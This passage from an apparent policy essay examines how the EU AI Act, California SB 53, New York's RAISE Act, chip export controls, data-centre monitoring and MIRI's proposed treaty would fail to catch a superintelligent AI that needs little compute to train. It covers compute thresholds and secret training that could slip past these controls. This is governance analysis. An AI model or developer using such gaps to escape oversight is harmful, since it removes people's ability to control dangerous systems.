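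The Act would therefore still apply, but someone would have to notice the model before it could be enforced. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026 (Mayer Brown, *EU AI Act News*, 2026). The unit that evaluates models has 36 staff (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). The EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The Office is unlikely to prioritise a small team with no customers.

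All these duties also depend on the developer putting the model on the EU market. In-house use counts only if it is essential to a product or service for others, or affects the rights of people in the EU. If Byrnes is right that a brain-like AI will become superintelligent before it is in general use, the duties would begin too late.

### California and New York would miss it

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The imagined system used a thousandth of that. The threshold already excludes most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026. Only developers above the threshold must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in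 revenue must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

California's legislators partly anticipated this problem. SB 53 includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in the future pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need more legislation. But the law gives no agency the power to designate models for coverage based on their capabilities. Instead, the Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and the Legislature decides whether to act on them.

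The department's instructions are hard to satisfy together. It should keep the definition of a frontier model in line with the real frontier, which could include a highly capable system trained with little compute. It should also aim for definitions that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. Developers can plan their compute in advance, but they can't measure a model's capability until it exists. The instructions also say that the category of large developers should cover "well-resourced" ones, so it would probably still exclude a developer with little money.

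*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that the way California implements the law will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. The state may also add more rules, since Governor Gavin Newsom has ordered agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). If those agencies want to cover capable systems that are cheap to train, they will need a test based on something other than compute or revenue.

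From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), by the trade publication The Paypers. The imagined developer would be exempt from both duties because its revenue would be below that threshold, however much compute it used. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes similar laws in all three states that have acted, the third being Illinois.

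### Sixteen chips are hard to find

Chip export controls limit which countries can buy advanced AI chips. They can make it hard for a rival to assemble 100,000 or more GPUs, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra. But if training needed only 10^23 FLOP, 16 H100s running at full speed could do it in about 72 days. Those chips fit in two standard servers, so there would be little to smuggle. A group with no data-centre chips could do the same work in about three months with 150 RTX 4090 gaming cards.

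Export controls would no longer stop a country from building an AI that needs far less compute, but they would still limit how much the country could do with it. A country with 100,000 H100s could run about a million copies of an AI that needs 10^14 FLOP/s, while one with ten million H100s could run 100 million. Larger clusters would also get better performance from the same method.

Monitoring data centres has a similar weakness. The 16 chips would draw about 26 kilowatts including overheads, while Amazon and Anthropic's site in New Carlisle has 1.1 gigawatts of capacity. Roughly 16 million H100 equivalents were running at the end of 2025, so inspectors who missed only one in a million would still have missed about 16, enough for the run. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes argues that knowing where the giant data centres are and what code they run would be "only marginally helpful", because tens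 of thousands of actors around the world could train a superintelligence once the method was known.

The forum post *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* explores what controlling hardware would then involve. It suggests keeping desktop computers substantially less powerful than a Raspberry Pi 4B, a hobbyist's computer that does about 1.35×10^10 FLOP/s. One Raspberry Pi would take more than 200,000 years to do 10^23 FLOP, but people can link thousands of them together, so the post recommends a safety factor of at least 1,000. Governments would also have to remove existing computers from homes and offices, though the post acknowledges this might just create a black market.

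### A treaty that also restricts research

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of superintelligence, have proposed controls on both chips and ideas. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Any cluster of more than 16 H100 equivalents (about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be kept at a monitored site.

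These limits work well together for LLMs. Sixteen H100s would need about two years at full speed to reach 10^24 FLOP, and DeepSeek-R1, a near-frontier model in 2025, took about four times that much compute. The limits would work badly if Byrnes is right, because the same 16 chips could do his estimated 2×10^22 FLOP in about two weeks. A method that needed slightly less than half that compute would require no approval.

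The imagined run of 10^23 FLOP would need approval and probably wouldn't get it. Inspectors would check that training runs of this size used only approved methods, so using a new learning algorithm would break the rules even though the run was under the cap. The developer could still train in secret on an unmonitored cluster.

Scher and colleagues propose restricting research on AI algorithms as well as capping compute, because a cap alone would weaken over time. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10^26 FLOP today would fit under the cap in just over four years. A sudden advance could weaken the cap faster and with little warning. They also expect paradigms other than deep learning to need far less compute, and admit that their proposed agreement "would not be robust to their success".

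They think that governments could enforce the restrictions through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering, since only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. The restrictions would begin with certain kinds of machine learning and could later extend to other paradigms that seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. But if Byrnes is right that the next paradigm will look irrelevant until it is nearly finished, officials would have little reason to restrict it in time.

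One objection is that a system for tracking researchers and centralising chips could help an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues accept that risk, but consider it smaller than the risk of a private company building superintelligence and leaving one to ten people in control of it. They also point out that the US government already restricts the publication of nuclear research. But nuclear weapons also require rare materials. A low-compute AI would need only the idea and some common chips, so controlling it would depend much more on keeping the idea secret.

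Byrnes thinks progress towards the next paradigm depends on researchers who experiment with toy models and publish their papers and code online. He considers regulation of this research so unlikely that discussing it is a waste of time, even if it would be a good idea.

### Campaigns against the wrong target

Byrnes wants general AI to arrive later, but he doubts that current campaigns to pause AI will delay it. The campaigns focus on LLMs, so a researcher working on a replacement can agree that LLMs are bad and present the new approach as the answer. Byrnes says that almost everyone he can think of who does this work already describes it in terms that suggest safety, such as "controllability", "robustness" or "interpretability". He believes these researchers are mostly sincere but mistaken, and expects them to persuade regulators.

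Byrnes's examples show how researchers promote their work, but they don't show that a campaign has moved money or talent towards it. His concern is still reasonable, because any rule that makes large training runs more difficult gives developers a reason to look for methods that need less compute. He still supports campaigns that educate the public about the risks of AI in general, which he expects to delay AI slightly and help safety research.

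### Would a compute cap slow algorithms too?

The transformer and other improvements save more compute at larger scales, which is a reason to be more optimistic about limits on compute. Using the MIT measurements, Forethought finds that better algorithms halved the compute needed about every 7 months between 2017 and 2025, as training runs grew. For someone limited to 10^18 FLOP throughout, the halving time would have been about 13 months.

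If the slower rate also applied under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a system that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would fit under the cap in about seven years instead of four. The wait could be much longer, because the slower rate still comes almost entirely from the switch to transformers. Forethought concludes that a cap on training runs would work better than people had thought, which reduces the need for a ban on algorithm research.

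The same reasoning counts against plans that let compute grow while trying to limit algorithmic progress. For example, *AI 2040* would let the largest training runs grow from 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 by 2035. Forethought thinks bigger runs would make undiscovered algorithmic improvements too obvious to miss. For example, if nobody had invented the transformer, even a badly built one would now beat an LSTM by a factor of perhaps 100.

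This argument is strongest for LLM pretraining, where researchers have measured the gains. Forethought thinks improvements in reinforcement learning also depend on scale, but says there is no conclusive evidence. The argument is much weaker against Byrnes, whose algorithm would not need a large run to show its value. One run at the 10^24 FLOP limit would use as much compute as 50 full-scale attempts of 2×10^22 FLOP each. A cap would therefore slow LLMs more than the search for a replacement that needs far less compute, and might encourage some LLM researchers to join that search.

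Forethought's argument weakens one of MIRI's reasons for restricting research, which is to stop the steady improvement of LLMs. It doesn't address the other, which is that a new paradigm might need very little compute from the start. If Greenblatt is right that the first human-level version would instead need about 10^27 FLOP, or 1,000 times the cap, the cap would block it, and researchers would have to find a more efficient version without building that one first.
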